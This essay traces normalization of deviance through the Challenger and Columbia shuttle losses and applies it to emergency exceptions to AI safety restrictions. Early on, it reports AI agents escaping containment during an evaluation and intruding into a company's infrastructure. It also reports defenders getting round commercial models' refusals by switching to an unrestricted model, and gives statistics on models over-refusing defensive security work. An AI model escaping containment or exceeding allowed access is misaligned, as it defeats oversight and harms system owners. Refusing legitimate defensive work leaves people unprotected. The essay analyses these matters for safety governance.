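# Normalization of deviance and the growing use of emergency exceptions to AI safety restrictions

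## Emergency exceptions and the ways they can become routine

An emergency exception lets people set aside a safety restriction under stated urgent conditions. Hospitals, navies, space agencies and transport regulators have such exceptions, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence have begun to write their own. These exceptions are meant for rare use, but some become routine, often without anyone having decided that they should.

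The case of a defensive AI shows why someone might want an emergency exception. A defensive AI is any AI system that protects people or infrastructure against attack, including attack by other AI systems. Suppose one guards a hospital's computers under two safety restrictions (rules or technical limits on what an AI system may do, or on what its developer may train or release). It may not attack any outside computer, and it needs a person's approval for risky actions, such as cutting off a server that the wards rely on. One night someone attacks the hospital with another AI, which is under neither restriction and tries thousands of routes at once. The defensive AI locates the machine directing the attack but may not attack it. It could still contain the damage by cutting off a third of the hospital's network, but the duty officer must approve that first and is still reading the fourth of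 sixty approval requests.

People can hardly oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, and oversight reduces the autonomy that makes the agents useful. An emergency exception would let the hospital lift the approval rule for an hour, or conceivably the ban on counter-attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* takes up the larger question of whether defensive AI that does what its operators intend can hold off hostile AI of comparable power. If the restrictions give the attacker the advantage, people lose the protection they built the defensive AI to provide.

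### A defence that had no exception to invoke

Something close to this happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attackers were agents that had escaped containment during an evaluation at OpenAI. *The Normalization of Deviance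 in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a sign of how real the danger has become.

Hugging Face staff needed to examine malicious payloads, with no intention of attacking anyone, but the safeguards on restricted models blocked them. They had no exception to invoke, so they did the work on a Chinese model that would accept it, and the restriction ended up protecting nothing. "You can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads," the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue has an interest in the point because his business depends on open models, and in its own disclosure, the company says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Yet within four days David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, had cited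 this one emergency to argue more generally that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges in which students defending live systems in a competition asked AI models for help. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. They refused 12.2 percent of requests overall and 43.8 percent of those about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the student's authority to do the work, against 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention of authority, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them. If so, the refusals were crude but had some basis, because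 an exception granted to anyone who types "I am authorized" is also available to attackers.

### The parts of an exception

A complete emergency exception specifies in advance what triggers it, who decides to use it, which restrictions it lifts, how long it lasts, and what happens afterwards.

Medicine has a well-developed emergency exception called "break-the-glass" access, which lets clinicians open a patient's record without the patient's consent when the need is urgent. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a system that requires verified evidence of an emergency, rather than the clinician's word alone. The system discloses only what the situation requires and holds the user accountable for the access.

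City management offers a useful template for deciding who may authorize an exception and how long it may last. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes rules for pausing the algorithms that run buildings, power and transport, and makes broader bodies responsible for longer pauses. A duty engineer may pause an algorithm for up to four hours when there is an immediate risk to safety or integrity, and must log the pause for review. A designated municipal controller may pause one for up to seventy-two hours when measures of equity, accessibility or service quality pass adopted thresholds. A civic board may impose a pause of up to thirty days, with a mitigation plan and public notice.

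The template needs care because the city suspends a machine, whereas an exception for a defensive AI suspends a limit on a machine. A mistaken pause interrupts service for some hours, but a mistaken counter-attack could disable a stranger's computers within seconds. A four-hour time limit does little against harm that takes a minute, so the exception has to rely more on limits to its scope. For example, the hospital might lift the approval rule for cutting off its own servers but keep the ban on attacking outsiders.

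A waiver is a formal decision that a particular requirement need not be met in a particular case. An override is the act of going past a warning, block or restriction, with or without a waiver. A duty officer who clicks through a block at three in the morning has overridden it, but whether anyone also granted a waiver depends on the procedure. In some organisations, only a technical authority can grant waivers. This body owns the safety requirements and is independent of the programme manager, so the person with the deadline cannot also grant the waiver. This arrangement causes delay, which matters little for a launch months away but a great deal during an intrusion.

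### Normalization of deviance

Even a well-drawn exception can become routine through repeated use. The standard account of how this happens is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because they have repeated it without disaster. She developed the idea by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For years before the accident, engineers and managers had accepted damage to rubber seals that the design did not permit. In her chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006), Vaughan argues that the first acceptance mattered most because it set the precedent for later decisions.

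Vaughan began by assuming that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but found that their actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report had seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers". Staff departed from the design specification, which ruled the damage out, by following NASA's review procedure, which told them how to assess an anomaly and decide whether to fly.

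In deliberate rule-breaking, by contrast, someone knows the rule, weighs the gain against the risk and goes ahead. Inspections and penalties sometimes deter that person. They do much less where everyone's paperwork is in order, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules will cure normalization. *Adverse Moral Selection*, drawing on earlier work, describes a similar pattern in medicine, where flagrant departures from standards persist for years, rarely from malice and typically under pressure to perform.

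Good outcomes keep the process going. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and people can take it as a warning or as proof that the system copes. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes the usual course in health care. Staff report near misses or skipped procedures, no patient is harmed, and the practice continues until it becomes routine on the ward.

A clean record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it feels. An operator might lift a restriction twenty times without a disaster. Even if those uses were alike and independent, the record would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a nearly 14 percent chance of disaster per use. At that rate, the chance of getting through all twenty uses without a disaster is about 5 percent (0.86 to the twentieth power). Emergencies are seldom alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

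Some rules are bad, and loosening them need not be a sign of normalization. For example, a safeguard that stops defenders from reading attack logs may be badly drawn, and a developer who rewrites it after studying the blocked requests has learned something. But an outsider sees only a looser rule, whether the cause was learning or normalization. Barkett and colleagues offer a partial test based on what a long series of revisions follows. Revisions that track new safety information point to learning, while those that track competitors' moves point to normalization. The test is not very informative about any single change, and it is probably weaker for defence than for commerce, because when an attacker acquires a more capable AI, that is both a rival's move and new safety information. Written reasons help to tell learning from normalization, provided the organisation writes them before it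 loosens the rule.

Vaughan's work also uses production pressure to explain why competent people go along with deviations from the rules. This is pressure to proceed that comes from schedule, cost, rivals or operations. At NASA it came from launch dates and tight budgets. In the hospital it would come first from the attack, and then from staff on every ward who want their server back.

Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers, even though no one is hiding it. NASA's top administrators depended on project groups for their engineering analysis, so once a group had concluded that an anomaly was acceptable, it passed that conclusion up to them. A hospital director who reviews the month's emergency exceptions will most likely be reading a summary by the team that asked for them.

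The burden of proof normally falls on those who want to proceed, who must show that doing so is safe. During the last flight of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers worried about a debris strike had to prove that the situation was unsafe, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a reversal of the usual requirement. An emergency exception deliberately shifts the burden in the same direction, because nobody can prove a countermeasure safe in four minutes. This may be reasonable for an hour, but it is a bad arrangement if the burden never shifts back and an officer who refuses the thirtieth request has to explain how it differs from the earlier ones.

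### Four kinds of drift

An exception can become routine in at least four ways, and an organisation may suffer from several at once.

1. People redefine the standard. NASA's reviewers came to class seal damage that the design ruled out as an acceptable risk.
2. Scrutiny of each request declines. Shuttle managers had "gradually become inured" to foam breaking off the fuel tank, in the words of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.
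3. Officials renew a temporary exception. A seventy-two-hour suspension gets a fresh signature every third day, and a year later it is still in force.
4. The wording of the exception widens. A clause about attacks in progress acquires the words "or imminent", and at the next revision "or likely".

Redefinition is normalization of deviance in the strict sense. Declining scrutiny often accompanies it, but can also result from alarm fatigue, the loss of attention to warnings after many that need no action. A duty officer who has approved fifty-nine harmless requests will barely read the sixtieth. A board or a legislature can renew or widen an exception openly and for good reasons. Doing so is normalization only when the absence of incidents so far has replaced a fresh argument for safety. Barkett and colleagues offer a testable prediction about widening. If normalization is at work in AI companies,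 the language of their safety policies should grow more permissive over time, and the provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched.

Counting exceptions catches only some of these changes. When scrutiny declines, the number of approvals may rise while the time spent on each one falls, so a reviewer needs both figures. A renewed exception can stay in the register as a single entry for years. Widened wording keeps every use in compliance, so only a comparison of the old and new text shows the change. Redefinition is the hardest to detect by counting, because the number of exceptions can drop to zero once people no longer have to file waivers for what used to be a departure.

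A count of zero can also mean that the exception is too hard to use. Approval may take longer than an attack, or staff may not ask because they fear the review that follows. The hospital then loses its systems without having used its emergency procedure, or its staff turn to a model outside the restriction, as Hugging Face's staff did. A register of approved exceptions shows neither outcome. To find them, a reviewer would also need records of refused or abandoned requests, and of emergencies in which nobody made a request.

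## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the pad. Each booster had steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each joint between them. A layer of putty was supposed to keep burning gas from reaching the rubber. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

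NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident. It recovered the boosters from 23 of them, and on 14 of those, hot gas had eroded, heated or leaked past at least one O-ring. Most of the record is in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

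In 1977 Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would squeeze the joint shut, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring. Thiokol did not expect this to cause much trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". His branch chief signed memos objecting to the design in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The investigators found no reply to either memo.

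In 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. The same entry noted that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure passed 40 percent of the expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted in December 1982 that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup, and they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. The joint no longer met a programme rule that flight systems must survive a failure and still end the mission safely, so NASA headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers recalled that they needed the waiver for that flight to go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied that the waiver and the flight were connected.

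Managers and engineers kept relying on the backup for the next three years despite the reclassification. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had approved the waiver on the assumption that the backup would work except when the parts happened to fit together badly.

### The same five steps, flight after flight

Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the enlarged edition of her 1996 book, describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment". She found a sequence that NASA repeated:

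1. Engineers find a signal of danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. NASA launches.

NASA and the contractor reviewed the O-ring damage mainly in the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that started with the contractor and went through Marshall and the programme office in Houston to NASA headquarters. The outcome of each review became the standard for the next.

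The first O-ring damage in flight did not go through the full sequence. After the second mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion ever found in a joint between segments. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the reviews for the third mission.

After gas eroded rings in two joints on flight 41-B, in February 1984, Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch, and in the laboratory a ring with a cut of 0.095 inch still held. On that basis NASA headquarters approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement". The design had allowed no erosion, but the working limit was now 0.090 inch, with a margin of 0.005 inch. NASA's deputy administrator asked for a formal review of the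 seals, and Thiokol delivered its final answer in August 1985, nine launches later.

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Gas blew past the primary O-ring in two joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, ordered a recap of every earlier incident. Thiokol named cold as a factor, warned that the next flight might have the same damage, and said the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable".

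Thiokol's analysis was 18 pages long at Marshall but had been cut to one chart by the time it reached headquarters. The chart described the damage as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for 41-C, using an earlier acceptance as grounds for a new one. It left out temperature, and it relied on redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years before. This was an example of structural secrecy, in which someone summarised a long briefing for busy people and left out the worrying part.

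Worse damage followed in April 1985 on flight 51-B, in a joint at the booster's nozzle. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June, engineers found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too, by 0.032 inch. The primary ring's loss was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch, and the maximum had been only 0.070 in a newer model. Mulloy's team traced the failure to the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the air in and mask a bad seal, so the team raised the pressure to 200. At the headquarters review on 2 July, nobody mentioned that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction.

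Thiokol and NASA both knew that the stronger leak check blew holes in the putty and that hot gas shot through those holes onto the rubber O-rings at ignition. Inspectors had found damage in the joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure in those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, they found it on more than half of flights. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage went from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the test pressure increased.

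Vaughan's *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) explains why this did not alarm the people doing the work. They preferred a ring they knew was properly seated, even if it eroded a little, because they believed there was a second ring behind it. When the erosion appeared as expected, they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), reviewing the same history, compared NASA's engineering experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation.

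The engineers ran tests, calculated limits and changed procedures, and much of this was a proper way to learn about a new machine. But at each review they only had to justify the latest departure from what had already been accepted, never the whole departure from the design requirement.

### A constraint that stopped no launch

In response to the 51-B damage, Marshall's problem committee and Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a problem this serious blocked launches until engineers had fixed it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

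Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights, from 51-F on 29 July 1985 to 61-C on 12 January 1986. Gas eroded or heated rings in the nozzle joints on five of them. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the next review and confirming that recent damage was within past experience and that the earlier reasoning still held. This test was much weaker than the written one because it checked whether the damage was familiar rather than whether it would happen at all.

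The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger was lost through a joint between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion model had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other. He answered that the weak leak check explained the nozzle failure, and that the joints between segments had already been getting the stronger check. His answer was reasonable if that explanation was right, but his own team had only just worked it out, from a single failure.

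Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and waived it, while also being responsible for the boosters' readiness to fly. A technical authority exists to keep those responsibilities separate. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, but officials there and at headquarters did not know about this constraint or its waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness for its last flight.

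In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted problems that had been open for more than six months to be closed. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a letter giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problems, although a task force was still trying to solve them. When asked why, he testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed anyway. Challenger flew five days later with no constraint listed and no recorded waiver, so the number of waivers fell from one per flight to zero.

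### What 24 safe flights could show

The reasoning that left a risk of nearly 14 percent open after twenty uses of an exception applies to shuttle flights too. For 24 flights, the highest failure rate p that a clean record does not rule out at 95 percent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

After 24 successful flights, the true risk of loss could still have been as high as 11.7 percent per flight, or about one in nine.

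NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than its engineers did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Showing from the flight record alone that the risk was that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

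The shuttle's 24 safe flights were only weak evidence for management's estimate of the risk over the engineers'. NASA had a 79 percent chance of that record at the engineers' failure rate and a nearly 100 percent chance at management's. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended at roughly 56 to 44 in management's favour, and other evidence supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with great care a builder might get the rate below 1 in 100 per rocket, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two of these rockets, so a rate of 1 in 100 for each meant about 1 in 50 per mission. Even at that rate, 24 successes in a row were more likely than not.

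Feynman also criticized how officials interpreted the damage. Because the erosion on 51-C was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test, they claimed "a safety factor of three". He compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The builder designed the beam not to crack at all, so there is effectively no safety factor left. The erosion model was also unreliable, since many of the data points behind it were twice or half the fitted value. With that much scatter, the 0.005-inch margin between predicted erosion and tested strength in 1984 provided very little assurance.

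Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, offer a general account in which past successes and gradual acclimatization change what decision-makers believe about their chances. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep "fine-tuning" the system as they try to learn from experience. In their view, this fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until something serious breaks. That last claim looks too strong for NASA, which did halt flights for other faults. For example, Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that it stopped to repair a cracked fuel duct on the main engine because the threat was plain. Past success seems to have misled NASA most about damage that the shuttle kept surviving.

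A run of successes also provides the least evidence about conditions it does not include. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, and Challenger's were at 31°F. The night before launch, managers and engineers compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (One of those twenty, the fourth mission, was never inspected because its boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. Thiokol's engineers had raised cold as a concern before the launch, so this is less likely to be one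 of the chance patterns people find when they search after an accident.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley re-examined these flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) to ask what the data available before the launch could have predicted. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet based on the paper's introduction, uses the case to show students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

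### Did the managers know?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the joints below 53°F. The Commission reconstructed the call in another chapter, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, its senior executive in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launch.

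Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, testified that his side had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. Lund remembered it the same way: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." When NASA asked for figures on how much the cold would slow the seal, Boisjoly said he had none. He could not quantify his evidence, which was soot he had seen on the 51-C hardware.

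The Commission concluded that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the O-rings' recent history or the engineers' objections, and would very probably have held the launch if they had. It judged the managers below them more harshly. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view as being that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. These are different charges, since someone who knows of a hazard and launches anyway has gambled with other people's lives, while someone who should have known has made a bad judgement.

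Vaughan rejects the first charge. By her account, the Thiokol engineers who objected on the last night had themselves assessed the risk and recommended flying throughout the years of damage. Some engineers did not oppose the launch, but the Commission called only opponents to testify. She reports that all but two agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. She also dismisses the rumour that NASA hurried so that President Reagan could speak to the crew during his State of the Union address, because NASA allowed no outside calls in the first 48 hours of a mission. And if the managers had believed the cold was dangerous, they could have used that afternoon's launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

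The afternoon window is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was still colder than the 53°F limit and the engineers' objection would have applied then too. The managers' decision not to wait shows that they gave the warning little weight, which is the point in dispute. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the engineers' opinions. Boisjoly swore that "there was never one positive, pro-launch statement ever made by anybody" in the room at Thiokol, but he also acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

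Vaughan's reading explains why Boisjoly lost the argument. NASA had kept the engineering culture of the Apollo moon programme, which required rigorous data behind a recommendation and did not accept intuition. That rule had once protected crews from hunches about what was safe. By 1986 the data on file supported flying, and the warning against it rested on a hunch that the launch schedule left no time to test.

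Vaughan's claim that the managers broke no rules is harder to accept. Her verdict that they made a mistake rather than committed misconduct depends on it, since Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that "rule violations were essential to misconduct" as she defined it. Yet the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had failed to report the launch constraint to Houston as the rules required. Part of the disagreement may be over language. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the Commission had misunderstood the terms NASA people used, and its chairman admitted to Mulloy that he found their use of "address" confusing. But however those terms are understood, procedure has failed when senior officials never hear of a launch constraint.

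The evidence from the summer of 1985 was also stronger than Vaughan suggests when she describes cold as a weak signal until the evening before the launch. By June, Thiokol had run bench tests in which a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. Russell sent these results to Marshall in August. On 31 July, Boisjoly had written to Lund that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be "a jump ball" whether the backup ring held, and that the result could be loss of life. Little suggests that anyone at NASA expected the crew to die, so Vaughan is more convincing than the Commission on the managers' motives, but the Commission is more convincing on what they should have known.

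The two accounts lead to different remedies. After the Commission reported, managers responsible for the flawed decisions transferred or retired early, and NASA rewrote its procedures. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that these changes left the budget pressure and the weak safety offices largely in place, and that NASA later lost Columbia in much the same way.

### The trouble with hindsight

Vaughan chose Challenger because it ended in disaster, and most famous examples of normalization of deviance were chosen for the same reason. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* calls it a seemingly universal truth that people find early warning signals after a major accident, which is a reason to be suspicious of these examples. Suppose investigators find drift in 90 percent of the organisations that have a disaster. Finding drift would be a serious warning if only 10 percent of organisations that never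 have a disaster also showed it, but would barely help predict a disaster if 80 percent did. Case studies of disasters cannot show how common drift is in organisations that never have one.

Vaughan tried to limit hindsight by reconstructing events in order and asking how each signal looked at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board followed her when it objected to Feynman's comparison of the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, because a person who plays roulette knows that the next shot may kill. The objection corrects how the comparison portrays the managers' state of mind, but it doesn't answer Feynman's main point that surviving one shot is poor evidence about the next, whatever the player believes. Careful chronology also doesn't remove the selection problem, since the case was still chosen because it ended in disaster.

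Feynman provided one check on that problem. He looked for the same slackening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found it. Under the civil aviation practice that NASA had started from, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure, and engineers certified a part for only half the time that two samples had run without one. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the same running time at which it had found a crack. Some then argued that a blade had failed only if it broke right through, which none had ever done. Finding this drift in a part that did not cause the accident makes it less likely that investigators merely imagined the drift in the boosters, but it also means that drift can go on for years without a disaster.

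*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes a model in which reviewers use long-run medical records to measure how often staff depart from a procedure when nothing goes wrong. Without this measurement, an investigator may blame one nurse for a "deviation" that the whole ward makes every day.

Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance. Such a review can show whether researchers in different industries use the term in the same way and keep reporting the same causes. It cannot show how often normalization ends in disaster unless the studies also followed organisations that normalized deviance without coming to harm. Adding more case studies that ended badly would make the pattern look more familiar, but it would not help predict disasters.

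Some of the Challenger evidence does not depend on hindsight. Ray objected in writing in 1977 and Boisjoly in July 1985, both before the accident. But engineers also warn of failures that never happen, and nobody has counted those warnings for the shuttle. The arithmetic is stronger evidence, because 24 successful flights were too few to support a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000, and would have been even if Challenger had landed safely.

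## Columbia: known foam strikes and 3,233 waivers

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, created a new safety office and flew 87 more shuttle missions without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after liftoff, a block of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck Columbia's left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

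NASA's pictures from 79 missions showed foam coming off on 65 of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the agency came to treat foam loss, which was forbidden, as a matter of routine repair.

### From forbidden debris to routine repairs

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal and could have broken off and hit the orbiter. Foam prevented the ice, but pieces of foam also broke off. Under NASA's design requirements, "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank" except material that normal heating wore away. Designers therefore built the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. Based on its estimated size, density and speed, the foam that hit Columbia in 2003 carried about 12,700 foot-pounds of energy, roughly two million times as much,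 although the wing took only part of it because the foam struck at a shallow angle.

Debris hit Columbia on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing that flight if they had known what the tank would shed, but they cleared later flights with that knowledge.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the tank attaches to the orbiter's nose. NASA classed the first known loss there as an "in-flight anomaly", which required a named organisation to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the tiles, and the paperwork contained nothing about correcting the foam loss itself. NASA later treated foam loss even less strictly.

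| Date | Foam loss | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known bipod loss, 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| 1990 | Losses on several missions | Reviewers began to call foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do between flights |
| January 1992 | Two large holes in the tank's foam | For the first time, the next mission flew with the anomaly still open |
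| June 1992 | Bipod piece of 26 by 10 inches, causing the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another not a safety issue |
| 1993 | Losses on two missions | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| From November 1997 | Unusually heavy loss from another part of the tank | Fixes over nine flights, then closure at an "acceptable level" |

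To address the problem, NASA's engineers drilled vent holes, thinned the foam and improved how they applied it. But the "acceptable level" after the 1997 repairs was the level seen on earlier missions, although the design required zero.

The two labels from June 1992 contradicted each other. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the threat did not endanger the crew or vehicle. "Accepted risk" meant that the threat might endanger them, but that NASA understood the circumstances and considered them unlikely to recur. Foam loss recurred on most flights, so it did not meet NASA's definition of an accepted risk. Managers still used the labels almost interchangeably.

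### STS-112 and the review that cleared the next flight

In October 2002, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch corner of the bipod ramp came off during mission STS-112 and gouged the insulation on a booster. STS-113 flew next, followed by Columbia's last mission, STS-107. NASA's mission numbers do not follow launch order.

The group that examined launch pictures recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew about. Programme managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. Unlike an anomaly, an action did not require an answer before the next launch. Managers set a deadline of 5 December, after STS-113's planned launch date, and then let it slip until after STS-107 was due to land. Programme rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action, so the papers for STS-107's readiness review contained nothing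 about the unresolved foam loss.

At the review for STS-113 on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued for flying. He said in his slides that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed and that experienced workers had applied the foam. But NASA had changed the design, and the other points showed at most that the next flight was as likely to lose foam as the last. Headquarters' safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA discovered two of those only when it re-examined old film for the investigation, and the seventh was Columbia's own. Even the four losses that NASA already knew about would have put the rate near 6 percent.

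NASA's senior safety official challenged the slides, and the participants agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". In doing so, they acknowledged that foam was dangerous but didn't require anyone to address the danger. They then cleared the launch.

NASA was under heavy production pressure. It had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have threatened that date and kept the station's crew in orbit past their 180-day limit. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the Board believed the workforce, who described a good deal of it.

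Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's last flight, had attended the October review without objecting. Five days after Columbia's launch, she reread the slides and wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Her email is hard to explain by normalization alone, because she could see that the argument was weak. But she was mainly worried about whether the same argument could justify flying the next mission, and she did not conclude that Columbia was in danger.

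### Why lucky escapes can lower the alarm

The shuttle had already had a serious near miss in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap struck Atlantis and left 707 marks. The debris knocked off a tile, but the gap happened to be over a thick aluminium plate. The commander, Robert Gibson, told the Board that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. NASA changed the nose cap's material and closed the matter.

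*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat such escapes as successes. In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed lower.

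In a second set of experiments, students ran the daily operations of a simulated rover for a payoff, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about past near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure to match.

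These results support the Board's view that surviving foam strikes made managers less wary. The experiments could also compare people who had experienced near misses with people who had not, which NASA's history alone does not allow. But the students played alone for a small reward, with no readiness review, colleagues or launch date. The experiments therefore show how near misses can weaken caution in individuals, but not how much of NASA's drift came from this and how much from the schedule.

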